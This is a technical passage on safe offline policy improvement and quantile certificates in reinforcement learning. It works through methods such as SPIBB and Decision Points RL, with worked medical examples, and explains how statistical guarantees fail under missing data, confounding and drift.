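An analyst can use importance weights to evaluate a policy without knowing how patients respond to treatment, but the weights of long episodes vary enormously. The alternative is to fit a model to the records that estimates the probability of each next state after each action, and use it to predict how a new policy would perform. This avoids multiplying probability ratios, but any error in the model carries over into the prediction.

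### A quantile over models

Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion (2010) is one way to allow for such errors. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the environments M that could have produced the records. In its simplest form, the criterion scores a policy π by the δ-quantile of its mean return μ(π, M) when M is drawn from this distribution, so the mean return is at least that high with probability at least 1 − δ.

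Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, state a version for policy improvement. It looks for the policy with the highest average of μ(π, M), subject to

Pr over environments { μ(π, M) ≥ μ(β, M) − ζ } ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is a shortfall the user will tolerate.

The criterion is a confidence statement about the mean, although it uses a quantile. Suppose we know from a hospital's records that policy B returns 0 in between 7% and 9% of episodes and 0.9 in the rest. Its mean return is then between 0.819 and 0.837, so any percentile of the mean is at least 0.819. The 5%-quantile of the return, however, is 0 for every failure rate in that range.

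The two quantities can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a new drug gives every patient the same return, and the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that this return is 0.8 and a 10% chance that it is 0.4. The 5th percentile of the mean is 0.4, although returns do not vary between patients.

The criterion's probability also differs from the one in a confidence bound because it describes the environment given one set of records. An analyst can therefore say that the mean is above the percentile with probability 95%, but that statement depends on what the analyst believed about environments before seeing the data.

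### Copying the old policy where data are thin

Finding the best policy under such a criterion is difficult. A common simplification considers only the worst environment compatible with the records. Even then, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proved in 2016 that maximising the worst-case improvement over the old policy is NP-hard. Maximising the worst-case mean return is easier but can give poor policies. In a gridworld test by Laroche and colleagues, this method produced a policy that stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, instead of going to the goal.

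Their own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), uses a simpler rule based on how often each action occurs in each state. If an action occurs fewer than N times in a state, the new policy takes it in that state with the same probability as the old one. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest value in the fitted model.

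Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with a state that has four actions, two of them rare in the records:

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Old policy | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | many | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | many | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but SPIBB does not raise its probability because the estimate is based on too few records. The relaxed version can also lower the probability of a rare action, so it drops action 1. It did better than the original in most of the experiments, but there is no proof that it is safe.

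For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ(π) ≥ μ(β) + [μ̂(π) − μ̂(β)] − (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA2^S/δ))

Here μ̂ is the mean return in the fitted model, V is the largest possible size of a return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The bound means that the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus a margin for model error. They describe the bound as Bayesian, but the inequality behind it limits how far observed frequencies can differ from the true ones over repeated data sets, as in HCPI.

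The margin grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of an episode. If V stays the same, doubling that length requires four times as many visits to each action to keep the same margin. With importance weights, the data needed can grow exponentially with length.

In absolute terms, however, the margin is far larger than the range of returns. The gridworld had 25 states, four actions, returns between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.95. For δ = 5% and N = 20, one of the thresholds in the experiments, the formula gives a margin of about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million visits to each action the policy changes. The guarantee therefore gives no information at the thresholds Laroche and colleagues used, and only the experiments support the method there.

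### An average over data sets

In the gridworld, the old policy had a mean return of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes, and trained a policy on each data set with each method.

Fitting a model and choosing the policy that performed best in it improved on the old policy on average, but sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large data sets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky result could make one of them look excellent. SPIBB avoided most of these mistakes. With a very good old policy in randomly generated environments, the two versions of SPIBB were the only methods that stayed safe in the worst runs.

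Laroche and colleagues measure this safety by a "1%-CVaR", which is the average of the mean returns of the worst 1% of trained policies. It is easy to confuse with the tail average of the return, but each policy's return is already averaged over episodes. The measure therefore shows how badly an unlucky data set can mislead the algorithm, which relates it to δ and not to α. An algorithm that always chose policy B would have a 1%-CVaR of 0.828, although B's return is 0 in its worst 1% of episodes.

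SPIBB also does not keep the new policy away from such outcomes. If one drug gives policy A's returns and another gives policy B's, and both are common in the records, SPIBB moves as much probability as it can to the drug with policy B's returns.

### A gap in a safety proof

A later variant, Soft-SPIBB, replaced the fixed threshold with a budget. Let e(s, a) measure the uncertainty about action a in state s, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. The new policy must satisfy

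Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε

in every state, where the sum runs over the actions. It can change a well-observed action a lot and a rare one a little.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found that the published safety proof for this variant fails. The proof assumes that the uncertainty at the next step is, on average, less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Each state receives only about half of the visits, so the uncertainty there is about √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption requires a factor below about 1.05. Scholl and colleagues also tested randomly generated environments and, for discount factors above 0.6, never found one where the assumption held for every state and action.

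Their repair adds a second requirement. In every state, the new policy must favour actions whose recorded returns were, on average, at least as high as those of the old policy's usual choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's mean return is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) below the old policy's, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return.

Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired version on Wet Chicken, a small problem in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but starts again if it goes over. The problem has 25 positions and five actions, and returns lie between 0 and 80. The old policy's mean return was 29.5. The table compares the mean return of the learned policies, averaged over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, with the guaranteed value.

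| Recorded steps | Repaired, Hoeffding | Repaired, empirical Bernstein | Guarantee for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

DUIPI, an older method, estimates the variance of each action's value and prefers actions with lower variance. Its bound is approximate because it treats values as normally distributed and ignores correlations between them. Even so, it is the only bound in the table that ever exceeds the old policy's mean.

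The bounds held in every run, which is reassuring but suggests they are loose. The proof for the repaired version requires the returns averaged for each action to be independent. Here they came from overlapping stretches of one long record, so the theorem does not strictly apply to this test.

The comparison could not include the original SPIBB. To guarantee a loss of at most 8, it would have needed about 2.07 million visits to each action it changed, so with any realistic amount of data it would have returned the old policy. (Scholl and colleagues report 1.83 million, which matches δ = 0.95 instead of 0.05.)

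### Several objectives, tested on sepsis records

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends Soft-SPIBB to problems with several rewards, in the spirit of Seldonian limits on harm. The user chooses how much weight each reward has in the search, but whatever the weights, the new policy must not do worse than the old one on any reward. The method enforces this by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions be at least as good on average as the old policy's for each reward.

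The guarantee covers the expected total of each reward, with the same kind of margin as before. It may share a weakness with Soft-SPIBB, because the requirement in the multi-objective method uses values computed from a fitted model. Scholl and colleagues could not see how to apply Hoeffding's inequality to such values, so they used observed returns in their repair.

The main test used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. Satija and colleagues grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The first reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second reward subtracted 10 for every treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state.

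| Policy | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, no limits | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, with limits | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, with limits | 86.8 | 2.5 |

These are doubly robust estimates from held-out records, since nobody treated a patient with the new policies. If we ignore the discount factor of 0.99, a survival return of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of patients survive, which is hard to believe when 82% survived under the doctors. Even the last row implies 93% survival. Satija and colleagues warn against reading their results as a sign that the policies are ready for use.

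The recommendations are easier to judge. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. The policy that maximised only survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, and the policy in the last row did so in 93. The limits may explain little of this difference, because the unconstrained method with equal weights had almost the same estimated returns.

The sepsis reward is also a special case in which the mean determines the tail. If the only possible returns are 100 and −100, a mean of μ implies that (100 − μ)/200 of patients die, so a lower bound on the mean gives an upper bound on the death rate. If the reward also included terms for blood pressure or length of stay, the mean would no longer determine the death rate.

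### Changing only a few decisions

Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning in 2020. It lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the recorded data so that, under its assumptions, the policy's estimated mean return is a lower bound on the true mean return. The guarantee doesn't cover the spread of returns.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a penalty can go wrong. In one example, eight of ten actions are disastrous, one is excellent, and one is mediocre but common in the records. The method chooses the mediocre action if the penalty is strong and may choose a disastrous one if it is weak.

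Decision Points RL changes the policy only at "decision points", states where some action occurs at least N times in the records and has an observed average return at least as high as the old policy's. In all other states, it leaves the decision to whoever makes it now. Training the new policy therefore doesn't require the old policy's action probabilities, though evaluating the new policy from the records may still require them.

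Decision Points RL evaluates an action by the returns that followed it. Suppose a common treatment leads to hundreds of different conditions, each rare but nearly all with good outcomes. A method that penalises uncertainty at each later state may reject the treatment. Decision Points RL can accept it because the treatment itself has been tried often enough.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's mean return is below the old one's by no more than

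(V/(1 − γ)) × √((1/N) ln(C/δ))

where C is the number of state-action pairs that occur at least N times. The number of possible states no longer appears in the formula. For the 25-state gridworld, a margin of 0.1 requires at most about 304,000 visits to each action, compared with SPIBB's 33 million.

This is still far more than most applications provide. Sharma and colleagues applied a version for continuous states to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using N = 50. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time and was the only method they tried with a higher estimated return than the doctors. But for N = 50 and δ = 5%, the margin in their theorem exceeds the largest possible value V whenever γ is above about 0.83. Having a doctor review each of the few recommended changes may offer more protection here than the theorem.

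### Why a quantile needs a longer memory

All these methods could in principle maximise a quantile instead of a mean, but they would have to plan differently. To maximise a mean, an algorithm works backwards using Bellman's recursion, in which the value of a state is the highest achievable average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This works because rewards already collected add the same amount to the total whatever happens next, so they cannot change which action gives the highest mean.

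A small example shows why the recursion fails for a quantile. A patient's first treatment yields a reward of 0 or 6 with equal probability, and the patient's condition afterward is the same either way. The doctor then chooses between a standard drug, which always yields 4, and a strong drug, which yields 10 with probability 92% and 0 otherwise.

| When to use the strong drug | Totals and probabilities | Mean | 5%-quantile |
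|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 (50%), 10 (50%) | 7 | 4 |
| Always | 0 (4%), 6 (4%), 10 (46%), 16 (46%) | 12.2 | 6 |
| Only after 0 | 0 (4%), 10 (96%) | 9.6 | 10 |
| Only after 6 | 4 (50%), 6 (4%), 16 (46%) | 9.6 | 4 |

Giving every patient the strong drug maximizes the mean, but giving it only to patients whose first treatment earned 0 maximizes the 5%-quantile. No rule that ignores the first reward achieves a 5%-quantile above 6, even if it chooses the drug at random.

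Now suppose the doctor reconsiders at the second step and maximises the 5%-quantile of the remaining reward. The strong drug fails 8% of the time, so its 5%-quantile is 0, while the standard drug's is 4. The doctor therefore gives everyone the standard drug, which lowers the 5%-quantile of the total from 10 to 4. This conflict between the original plan and the later choice is called time inconsistency.

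The first of two ways around this problem is the two-stage search of Linn and colleagues, which fixes a threshold and maximises the probability of reaching it. If the threshold is 10, a patient with a reward of 0 so far can reach it only with the strong drug, while a patient with 6 is certain to reach it with the standard drug. The probability of reaching the threshold is a mean, so Bellman's recursion works again, as long as the state includes the reward collected so far.

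The second tracks the tail level instead. Li and colleagues developed this recursion for known environments, and *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The algorithm divides the allowed failure probability between the possible next states. In the example, it can allow a 10% failure rate after a first reward of 0 and none after 6, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%. After 0, the strong drug's 10%-quantile is 10, and after 6, the standard drug's worst result is 4, so both branches reach a total of 10.

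The best plan is troubling when each episode is a different patient, because it gives the riskier drug to the patients who have already done badly, and 8% of them end up with nothing. The quantile criterion allows this because the patients who end up with nothing are only 4% of all patients.

An HCPI-style search for a better quantile should therefore include policies whose actions depend on past rewards. The test after the search can stay the same, because importance weights remain valid when π's action probabilities depend on the whole history, as long as the records contain that history.

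### Learning a quantile-optimal policy online

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also studied how quickly an algorithm can learn such a policy online, without knowing the environment. Before each episode, their algorithm considers all the environments compatible with the data so far and chooses the policy with the highest quantile in the most favourable of them. It then runs that policy for the episode. If the policy does worse than expected, the new data rule out the environments in which it looked good.

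They measure performance by regret, the sum over episodes of the difference between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy used. With K episodes of T steps, S states and A actions, their bound on the regret is of order

(2/κ)^(T+1) × T × √(SAKT)

apart from logarithmic factors. The constant κ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much probability sits exactly at the relevant quantiles. When it is small, a slight error in the estimated probabilities can shift the quantile a long way, and the proof lets this sensitivity multiply at every step.

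Each reward is at most 1, so the regret cannot exceed KT. With ten steps and κ = 0.1, the bound falls below this trivial limit only after more than 10²⁶ episodes. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor can be avoided, and they give no practical procedure for the planning step, which has to search over policies and environments together. Hau and colleagues instead adapt Q-learning to value at risk, without a model of the environment. Their algorithm converges, but with no guarantee of how fast.

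*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) removed the exponential dependence on episode length. Its new algorithm plans with a buffered quantile, the average of the quantiles over a short range of levels just below α. This average changes gradually when the probabilities change, whereas the quantile itself can jump. If the range extends down to 0, the buffered quantile is the tail average.

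The new regret bound is of order

e^(α/ω) + T²√(SAK)

again apart from logarithmic factors. Here ω measures how close any policy comes to a jump in its quantile. For one policy, it is the gap between α and the probability of a return strictly below the α-quantile, and the bound uses the smallest gap over all policies.

In the two-drug example, the best policy returns less than 10 in 4% of episodes, so its gap is one percentage point, and no other policy in the table has a smaller one. The first term of the bound is then e⁵, or about 150. If the strong drug failed 9.8% of the time instead of 8%, the gap would be a tenth of a percentage point and the term would be e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Some dependence on the gap is unavoidable, because the same paper also proves that on some problems every algorithm has regret of at least order (T/ω)√(AK).

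Their hardness result shows that even an apparently simpler task, computing the exact quantile of one fixed policy's return in a known environment, is PP-hard with just two states and one action. This means it is at least as hard as any NP problem. The difficulty comes from the number of possible totals. If each of 50 steps adds either nothing or an amount specific to that step, there can be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different totals, whereas computing the mean only requires adding 50 averages.

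Under standard complexity assumptions, the result rules out a fast exact method that works for all problems. Certification is still possible, because an analyst who knows the environment can simulate episodes and bound the quantile from the results. If rewards are small whole numbers, the return can take only a few distinct values, so even the exact calculation is easy.

Neither online algorithm suits a hospital that has only a fixed set of records. Both deliberately try policies that might be excellent, whereas a high-confidence method returns a policy only when the evidence for it is strong. A regret bound also limits the total shortfall over many episodes but does not guarantee how well the policy used in any one episode performs.

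### Learning the whole return distribution

Time inconsistency affects choosing a policy, but not evaluating one. Once π is fixed, the distribution of its remaining return from a state follows from the distributions at the next states. Distributional reinforcement learning uses this relation to learn the whole distribution from recorded steps. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues note that most of these methods choose actions by mean return. However, an analyst can also read a quantile from the learned distribution.

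A common version learns a set of quantiles for each state and action. For each recorded step, it draws the next action from π and forms the target

reward + γ × (a return drawn from the learned distribution at the next state and action)

It then adjusts each quantile by quantile regression. For the 5%-quantile, the loss is 0.95 for an estimate one unit above the target and 0.05 for an estimate one unit below it. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the targets lie below the estimate. The method needs no importance weights because the next action comes from π, but it relies on the Markov assumption and on accurate predictions in states that the records rarely contain.

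Even unlimited data do not guarantee an accurate estimate of the tail. Suppose a treatment has ten steps, each with a 2% chance of failure, and the return is 0 if any step fails and 1 otherwise. The treatment fails for about 18% of patients (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so the true 5%-quantile of the return is 0.

Suppose the method tracks ten quantiles, at the levels 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. At the last step, only 2% of returns are 0, so all ten quantiles are 1 and the failures disappear from the learned distribution. At the step before, the method again includes only that step's own 2% of failures, because the later failures are already missing. The same happens at every earlier step, so the final estimate of the 5%-quantile is 1. Tracking 200 quantiles would largely solve the problem here, but rarer failures could still disappear.

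A good overall fit does not guarantee an accurate quantile estimate either. Researchers often measure the error of a learned distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which for returns is the area between the true and estimated distribution functions. As in the earlier example of policy C, a tiny error of this kind can move the 5%-quantile from 0.9 to 0.

The buffered quantile makes it possible to use such an error measure. If the distance is at most W and the buffer averages over levels from α − η to α, the buffered quantile is wrong by at most W/η. It is also never higher than the α-quantile, so

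α-quantile ≥ estimated buffered quantile − W/η

For policy A, with W = 0.001 and η = 0.02, this gives a lower bound of about 0.608 − 0.05 = 0.558 on the 5%-quantile. With W = 0.01, the bound drops to 0.108.

This is a certificate only if the analyst has a number W that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for the data set in hand. A theorem that the error shrinks like 1/√n times an unknown constant shows that the method works with enough data, but does not provide W. Large-sample intervals for the quantile itself are another option, but they usually require a smooth density of returns around the quantile, and policies like B and C have no density there.

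Simulating more treatments from a fitted model cannot correct errors in the model. Suppose the true chance of failure is 0.6% per step, so that 5.8% of ten-step treatments fail, and the analyst fits a model to 2,000 recorded steps. About 15% of such data sets contain eight or fewer failures, which gives a fitted rate of at most 0.4%. The analyst can then simulate a million treatments, find that at most about 3.9% fail, and compute a DKW margin of only 0.12 percentage points. The simulation appears to prove that the policy meets a 5% limit on failures, even though the true rate is 5.8%. The margin covers only the randomness of the simulation, not the error in the fitted rate.

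A learned distribution is safer when the guarantee does not depend on its accuracy. It can guide the search for a policy, suggest a threshold q₀, or serve as the model in a doubly robust estimate. An exact weighted bound on separate records, as in HCPI, then keeps the error rate at most δ, however poor the model is.

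## When the data cannot support the guarantee

An exact weighted bound does not need a correct model of the environment, but the records it uses must cover every action the new policy may take, include the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, and come from the conditions that future patients will face. If the records fail any of these requirements, the real error rate can be far above δ. Some defects invalidate both certificates, while others invalidate only the quantile certificate.

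### Actions the old policy never took

Suppose doctors have always used an established drug, which returns 0.9 for 98% of patients and 0 for the rest. The new policy gives this drug with probability 0.9 and an untried drug with probability 0.1. Every record has a weight of 0.9/1 = 0.9. The table compares the averages an analyst would get from unlimited records with the true values in two cases, one where the untried drug always returns 0.9 and one where it always returns 0. A return below 0.5 counts as a failure.

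| | Weighted average | True value if the untried drug always works | True value if it always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.794 | 0.884 | 0.794 |
| Share of successes | 0.882 | 0.982 | 0.882 |
| Share of failures | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.118 |

Thomas proves that, without overlap, weighting cannot overestimate the mean of any quantity that is never negative. This applies to all three rows. Underestimating the mean return or the share of successes is safe, but underestimating the share of failures is dangerous because a policy that fails 11.8% of the time appears to fail only 1.8%. With more records, the upper bound only gets closer to 1.8%, so an analyst who counts failures will almost certainly certify a 5% limit that the policy may break. An analyst who counts successes can never certify that limit, because the weighted share of successes cannot exceed 90%.

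The mean certificate is safe only because no return here is negative. If returns ranged from −1 to 0, weighting would count every missing episode as a 0, the best possible return, so the analyst would have to rescale the returns before weighting them.

Whether the bound on the mean holds also depends on how the analyst computes it. Normalised weights, which divide by the total weight, give an estimate of 0.882 here, although the true mean may be 0.794. In Thomas's counter-example, two outcomes worth 0 and 1 are equally likely under the new policy, but only the outcome worth 1 can appear in the records. The normalised estimate is therefore 1, although the true mean is 0.5. A bound on the mean taken from a confidence band can also fail if the band's upper limits come from weighted counts of low returns. The estimated distribution function stops at 0.9, so this method in effect counts the missing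 10% of patients among those with the best returns.

In a problem with one decision per patient, the analyst can correct the failure count by adding the new policy's total probability of untried actions. Here that gives 0.018 + 0.1 = 0.118, which is right in the worst case, where every untried action fails. A quantile certificate is therefore possible only if the new policy's total probability of untried actions is below α.

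For longer episodes, the missing probability also depends on how often the new policy reaches the states where it would take an untried action. The average weight should fall short of 1 by exactly the missing probability, but the average is noisy. In the earlier ten-step example, its standard error over 560 episodes is about 0.12, which is too large to detect that 5.6% of the new policy's probability was missing. Detecting such a gap takes about as much data as certifying the policy by counting successes.

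Records from one source can cover actions that another source never takes. Suppose one hospital always uses drug A and another always uses drug B, both see the same kinds of patients and contribute the same number of records, and the new policy picks each drug half the time. If the analyst weights each record by its own hospital's policy, every weight is 0.5 and half of the new policy's probability is missing. Dividing the new policy's probability by the average of the two hospitals' probabilities makes every weight 1. Chandak and colleagues point out that this method requires the complete behaviour policies, whereas ordinary weighting needs only the probability of the action taken.

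Overlap can also hold in theory when the data contain none of the paths the new policy often takes. In one of Thomas's gridworld tests, the new policy followed a single path in about half of its episodes. The old policy had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ of producing that path, and the path never appeared in 4 million episodes. The average weighted return stayed far below the new policy's true mean of 0.97. The normalised estimates began near the old policy's mean of 0.90 and had hardly moved by the end. If the path had led to failures, a weighted count of failures would have included none of them.

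Point estimates of a quantile can be badly wrong in these cases. When the weights sum to too little for the estimated distribution function to reach α, UnO uses the highest recorded return as its estimate of the α-quantile. Chandak and colleagues treat this as a small-sample problem because it disappears with enough data when overlap holds, but without overlap it may persist however much data is collected.

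### Catastrophes missing from the records

Suppose a hospital has 500 episodes from the new policy itself, all with a return of 0.9. The only other possible result is a disaster with a return of −1,000. As with the 30 episodes from policy C, the bootstrap and the t-test both give a lower bound of 0.9, because neither allows for results missing from the records.

If each episode has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the true mean is about −0.10. The probability that 500 episodes contain no disaster is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so both methods give a false bound in at least that share of data sets.

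An exact bound has to allow for any disaster rate that the records have not ruled out. For every rate below 0.597%, the chance of 500 episodes without a disaster is above 5%. A method with an error rate of at most 5% can't exclude any of these rates, so its bound after 500 good episodes cannot be higher than

0.9 − 0.00597 × 1,000.9 ≈ −5.1

The standard inequalities give even lower bounds, about −16 for empirical Bernstein and −54 for Hoeffding. These bounds are valid, but a hospital could rarely use them to approve a policy. Since better statistical methods would not help much, the hospital would need more episodes or a medical reason to believe that such disasters are rarer or less severe.

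The exact bound also depends on the analyst's value for the worst possible return. Chandak and colleagues suggest calculating it from the lowest possible reward. For example, if no step's reward is below −1 and γ is 0.99, no return can be below −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the analyst instead used the worst return in the records, the guarantee would be lost, because a worse return may be possible.

The quantile certificate barely changes. The same 500 episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of episodes return less than 0.9, well within a 5% limit.

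Both calculations assume that the episodes are independent. Suppose that failures come from contaminated drug batches, as in the earlier pooling example, and that all 500 patients received the same batch. The hospital then has only one observation of contamination. If 8% of batches are contaminated, there is a 92% chance that the hospital sees no failures and certifies that at most 5% of future patients will fail, although the true figure is 8%. Counting batches instead of patients would avoid this error, but the hospital would then need 59 clean batches to certify the same bound.

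### Estimating the old policy's probabilities

When the analyst has to estimate the doctors' action probabilities from their past decisions, the errors multiply over the steps of an episode. In the earlier ten-step example, an episode fails only if the policy takes its preferred action at every step. That action has probability 0.5 at each step under the old policy and 0.75 under the new one. Let failures return 0 and all other episodes 1.

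| Estimated probability of the preferred action under the old policy | Estimated mean return | Estimated share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.64 | 16% |
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.94 | 5.6% |
| 0.55 | 0.64 | 2.2% |

These are the values that the weighted averages would approach with unlimited episodes if the estimated probability stayed wrong. When the estimated probability is too high, the mean certificate is only conservative, but the policy appears to satisfy a 5% limit on failures when it does not. When the estimated probability is too low, the estimated mean is far too high. The mistake is obvious here because the estimated mean exceeds 1, and no return can. A probability estimated from 100 decisions has a standard error of 0.05, so errors of this size are common.

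If the records contain everything the doctors used to choose treatments, the estimated probabilities and the weighted estimates both approach their true values as the data grow. With finite data, however, the weighted averages are biased, and the exact bounds require unbiased ones. Chandak and colleagues conclude that UnO cannot guarantee its coverage here, though it can still give point estimates and approximate bootstrap intervals. An exact bound on the mean also loses its coverage guarantee.

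### Confounding

The problem is more serious if the doctors used information that is missing from the records. Suppose half of the patients are frail, which doctors can see but do not record. They give a drug to 20% of frail patients and 80% of the others. The drug has no effect on the return, which is 0 for 16% of frail patients and 0.9 for everyone else.

The new policy gives the drug to everyone. Its true return distribution is that of policy B, which fails in 8% of episodes and has a mean return of 0.828. But only one in five of the treated patients in the records is frail. An analyst who sees that doctors treated half of all patients gives each treated patient a weight of 2, and so estimates a failure rate of 3.2% and a mean return of 0.871. With enough records, the hospital would falsely certify that the policy fails in at most 5% of episodes and that its mean return is at least 0.85.

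Recording the probabilities solves the problem. If a computer had made the decisions and stored 0.2 or 0.8 with each one, the weights of treated patients would be 1/0.2 = 5 for the frail and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the others. The weighted failure rate would then be 0.1 × 0.16 × 5 = 8%, which is correct. The analyst doesn't need to know which patients were frail, or even that the probabilities depended on frailty.

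Chandak and colleagues prove this result in general, including when the two policies see different information. In their example, an old automated loan approval system may have used race or gender, which the law no longer allows its replacement to use. The analyst can evaluate the replacement without those attributes, as long as the old system stored the probability of each decision.

Overlap must still hold for the information the old policy used. If the doctors had never treated frail patients, the records would contain many treated patients and nothing would look wrong, but no weighting could show how frail patients respond to the drug.

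Statistical tests can sometimes detect that the records omit something important. Shi reports how one of the two tests used on the diabetes records performed in a simulation where a tiger waits behind one of two doors and listening for it indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. With at least 100 episodes, the test almost always detected that up to seven past observations were not enough. When the researchers added the tiger's position to the data, the false alarm rate mostly stayed near the intended 5%.

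Frailty could produce a similar pattern, because a frail patient's early results would keep helping to predict later ones. But the test needs several steps per patient, and a positive result would not show whether the missing information had influenced the doctors' choices.

### A different population

A certificate for one hospital's patients may not hold at another. As with the tail average, the analyst can allow for this with a margin ε, the largest possible difference between the new policy's distribution functions in the two populations. To certify a limit of α in the second population, the analyst needs evidence for a limit of α − ε in the first.

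Suppose up to 3% of future patients belong to a group absent from the records, and the others resemble past patients. Even if every patient in the new group fails, the distribution function can't change by more than 0.03, so ε is at most 0.03. A 5% limit on the failure rate among future patients then requires a 2% limit among past patients. Establishing the 2% limit with records from the new policy itself takes 149 episodes without a failure, instead of 59 for a 5% limit. If the new group could make up 5% of patients, no number of past episodes would be enough.

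A lower bound on the mean falls by at most ε times the range of possible returns. At ε = 0.03, that is 0.03 if returns lie between 0 and 1, but about 30 if a return could be as low as −1,000. The mean certificate is therefore sensitive to how bad the new group's results could be, while the quantile certificate is sensitive to the group's size. For example, Policy C fails in 4% of episodes, so it can't receive a 5% quantile certificate if ε is above 0.01, yet at ε = 0.01 its mean could fall by only about 0.01.

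The old records usually contain no information about ε. Chandak and colleagues say that when a shift can be abrupt and arbitrary, the user probably has to set ε from knowledge of the application.

### Conditions that drift

Gradual change is easier to handle because it may leave a trend in the records. Suppose the new policy's failure rate has risen steadily from 1% to 7% over the recorded period. An analyst who ignores the order of the episodes estimates a rate of 4% and, with enough data, certifies a 5% limit, but the next patient faces a 7% risk. Ignoring the order also overstates the mean return. If failures return 0 and successes return 0.9, the average over the records is 0.864, but the mean has fallen to 0.837 by the end of the period.

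UnO can forecast the distribution function instead of averaging it. At each key point κ, it fits a curve to the single-episode estimates ρᵢ × 1(Gᵢ ≤ κ) as a function of the episode number and extends the curve to a future episode. The extended values at all the key points together form the forecast.

The wild bootstrap provides the confidence intervals by refitting the curve to artificial data sets and measuring how much the forecasts vary. To create each data set, it multiplies each episode's deviation from the fitted curve by a random factor, such as +1 or −1, and adds the result back to the curve. Each deviation stays with its own episode because some episodes are much noisier than others, especially if different behaviour policies produced them. The intervals are approximate, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of past episodes.

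Forecasting also takes more data. If the noise is equal throughout, the value of a fitted straight line at the end of the records has four times the variance of a simple average, and the value of a fitted quadratic has nine times the variance. The analyst needs proportionally more episodes for the same precision.

Chandak and colleagues tested this method on a simulated recommender system with five items, in which users' interest in each item changed over time. A policy that chose items at random generated 1,000 episodes. The evaluation policy was close to the best one for episode 1,001, and the task was to bound its return distribution in that episode. They compared several speeds of drift, with 30 trials and δ = 0.05.

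Without drift, the ordinary band and the wild-bootstrap band both approximately contained the true distribution, and the ordinary band was narrower. With drift, the ordinary band did not adequately contain it and could be far off at high speeds. The wild-bootstrap band was more accurate at every drift speed, though it widened as the fluctuations grew.

This is good evidence that ignoring drift can invalidate a certificate. It is weaker evidence that the wild bootstrap has an error rate of 5%, because there were only 30 trials and the method is approximate. The method also assumes that one smooth family of curves describes both the past and the next episode. The analyst can check whether a curve fits the past, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

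A trend in old data also cannot show changes that the new policy will cause, such as faster bacterial resistance to an antibiotic that the policy uses more often.

### Returns with jumps

Each of these problems can change an estimated probability by a percentage point or two. As policy C showed, a change of that size can move the 5%-quantile from 0.9 to 0 while the mean hardly changes. If returns vary continuously but few lie near the quantile, the quantile can also move a long way, though without a jump.

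Quantile estimates can be unstable even with good data. Suppose a policy fails in 5.2% of episodes, returning 0, and returns 0.9 otherwise, so its 5%-quantile is 0. With 1,000 episodes from the policy itself, about 36% of data sets contain fewer than 50 failures and give an estimated 5%-quantile of 0.9. More data makes this mistake rarer, but a failure rate closer to 5% would require far more data for the same effect.

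Certifying the probability that the return falls below a fixed threshold is more informative than bounding a quantile. In the example, 52 failures among 1,000 episodes show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 6.5% of episodes return less than 0.5. If the limit is 5%, the policy still doesn't pass, but the hospital can see that it came close. The lower bound on the 5%-quantile is 0, the same as it would be for a policy that fails half the time.

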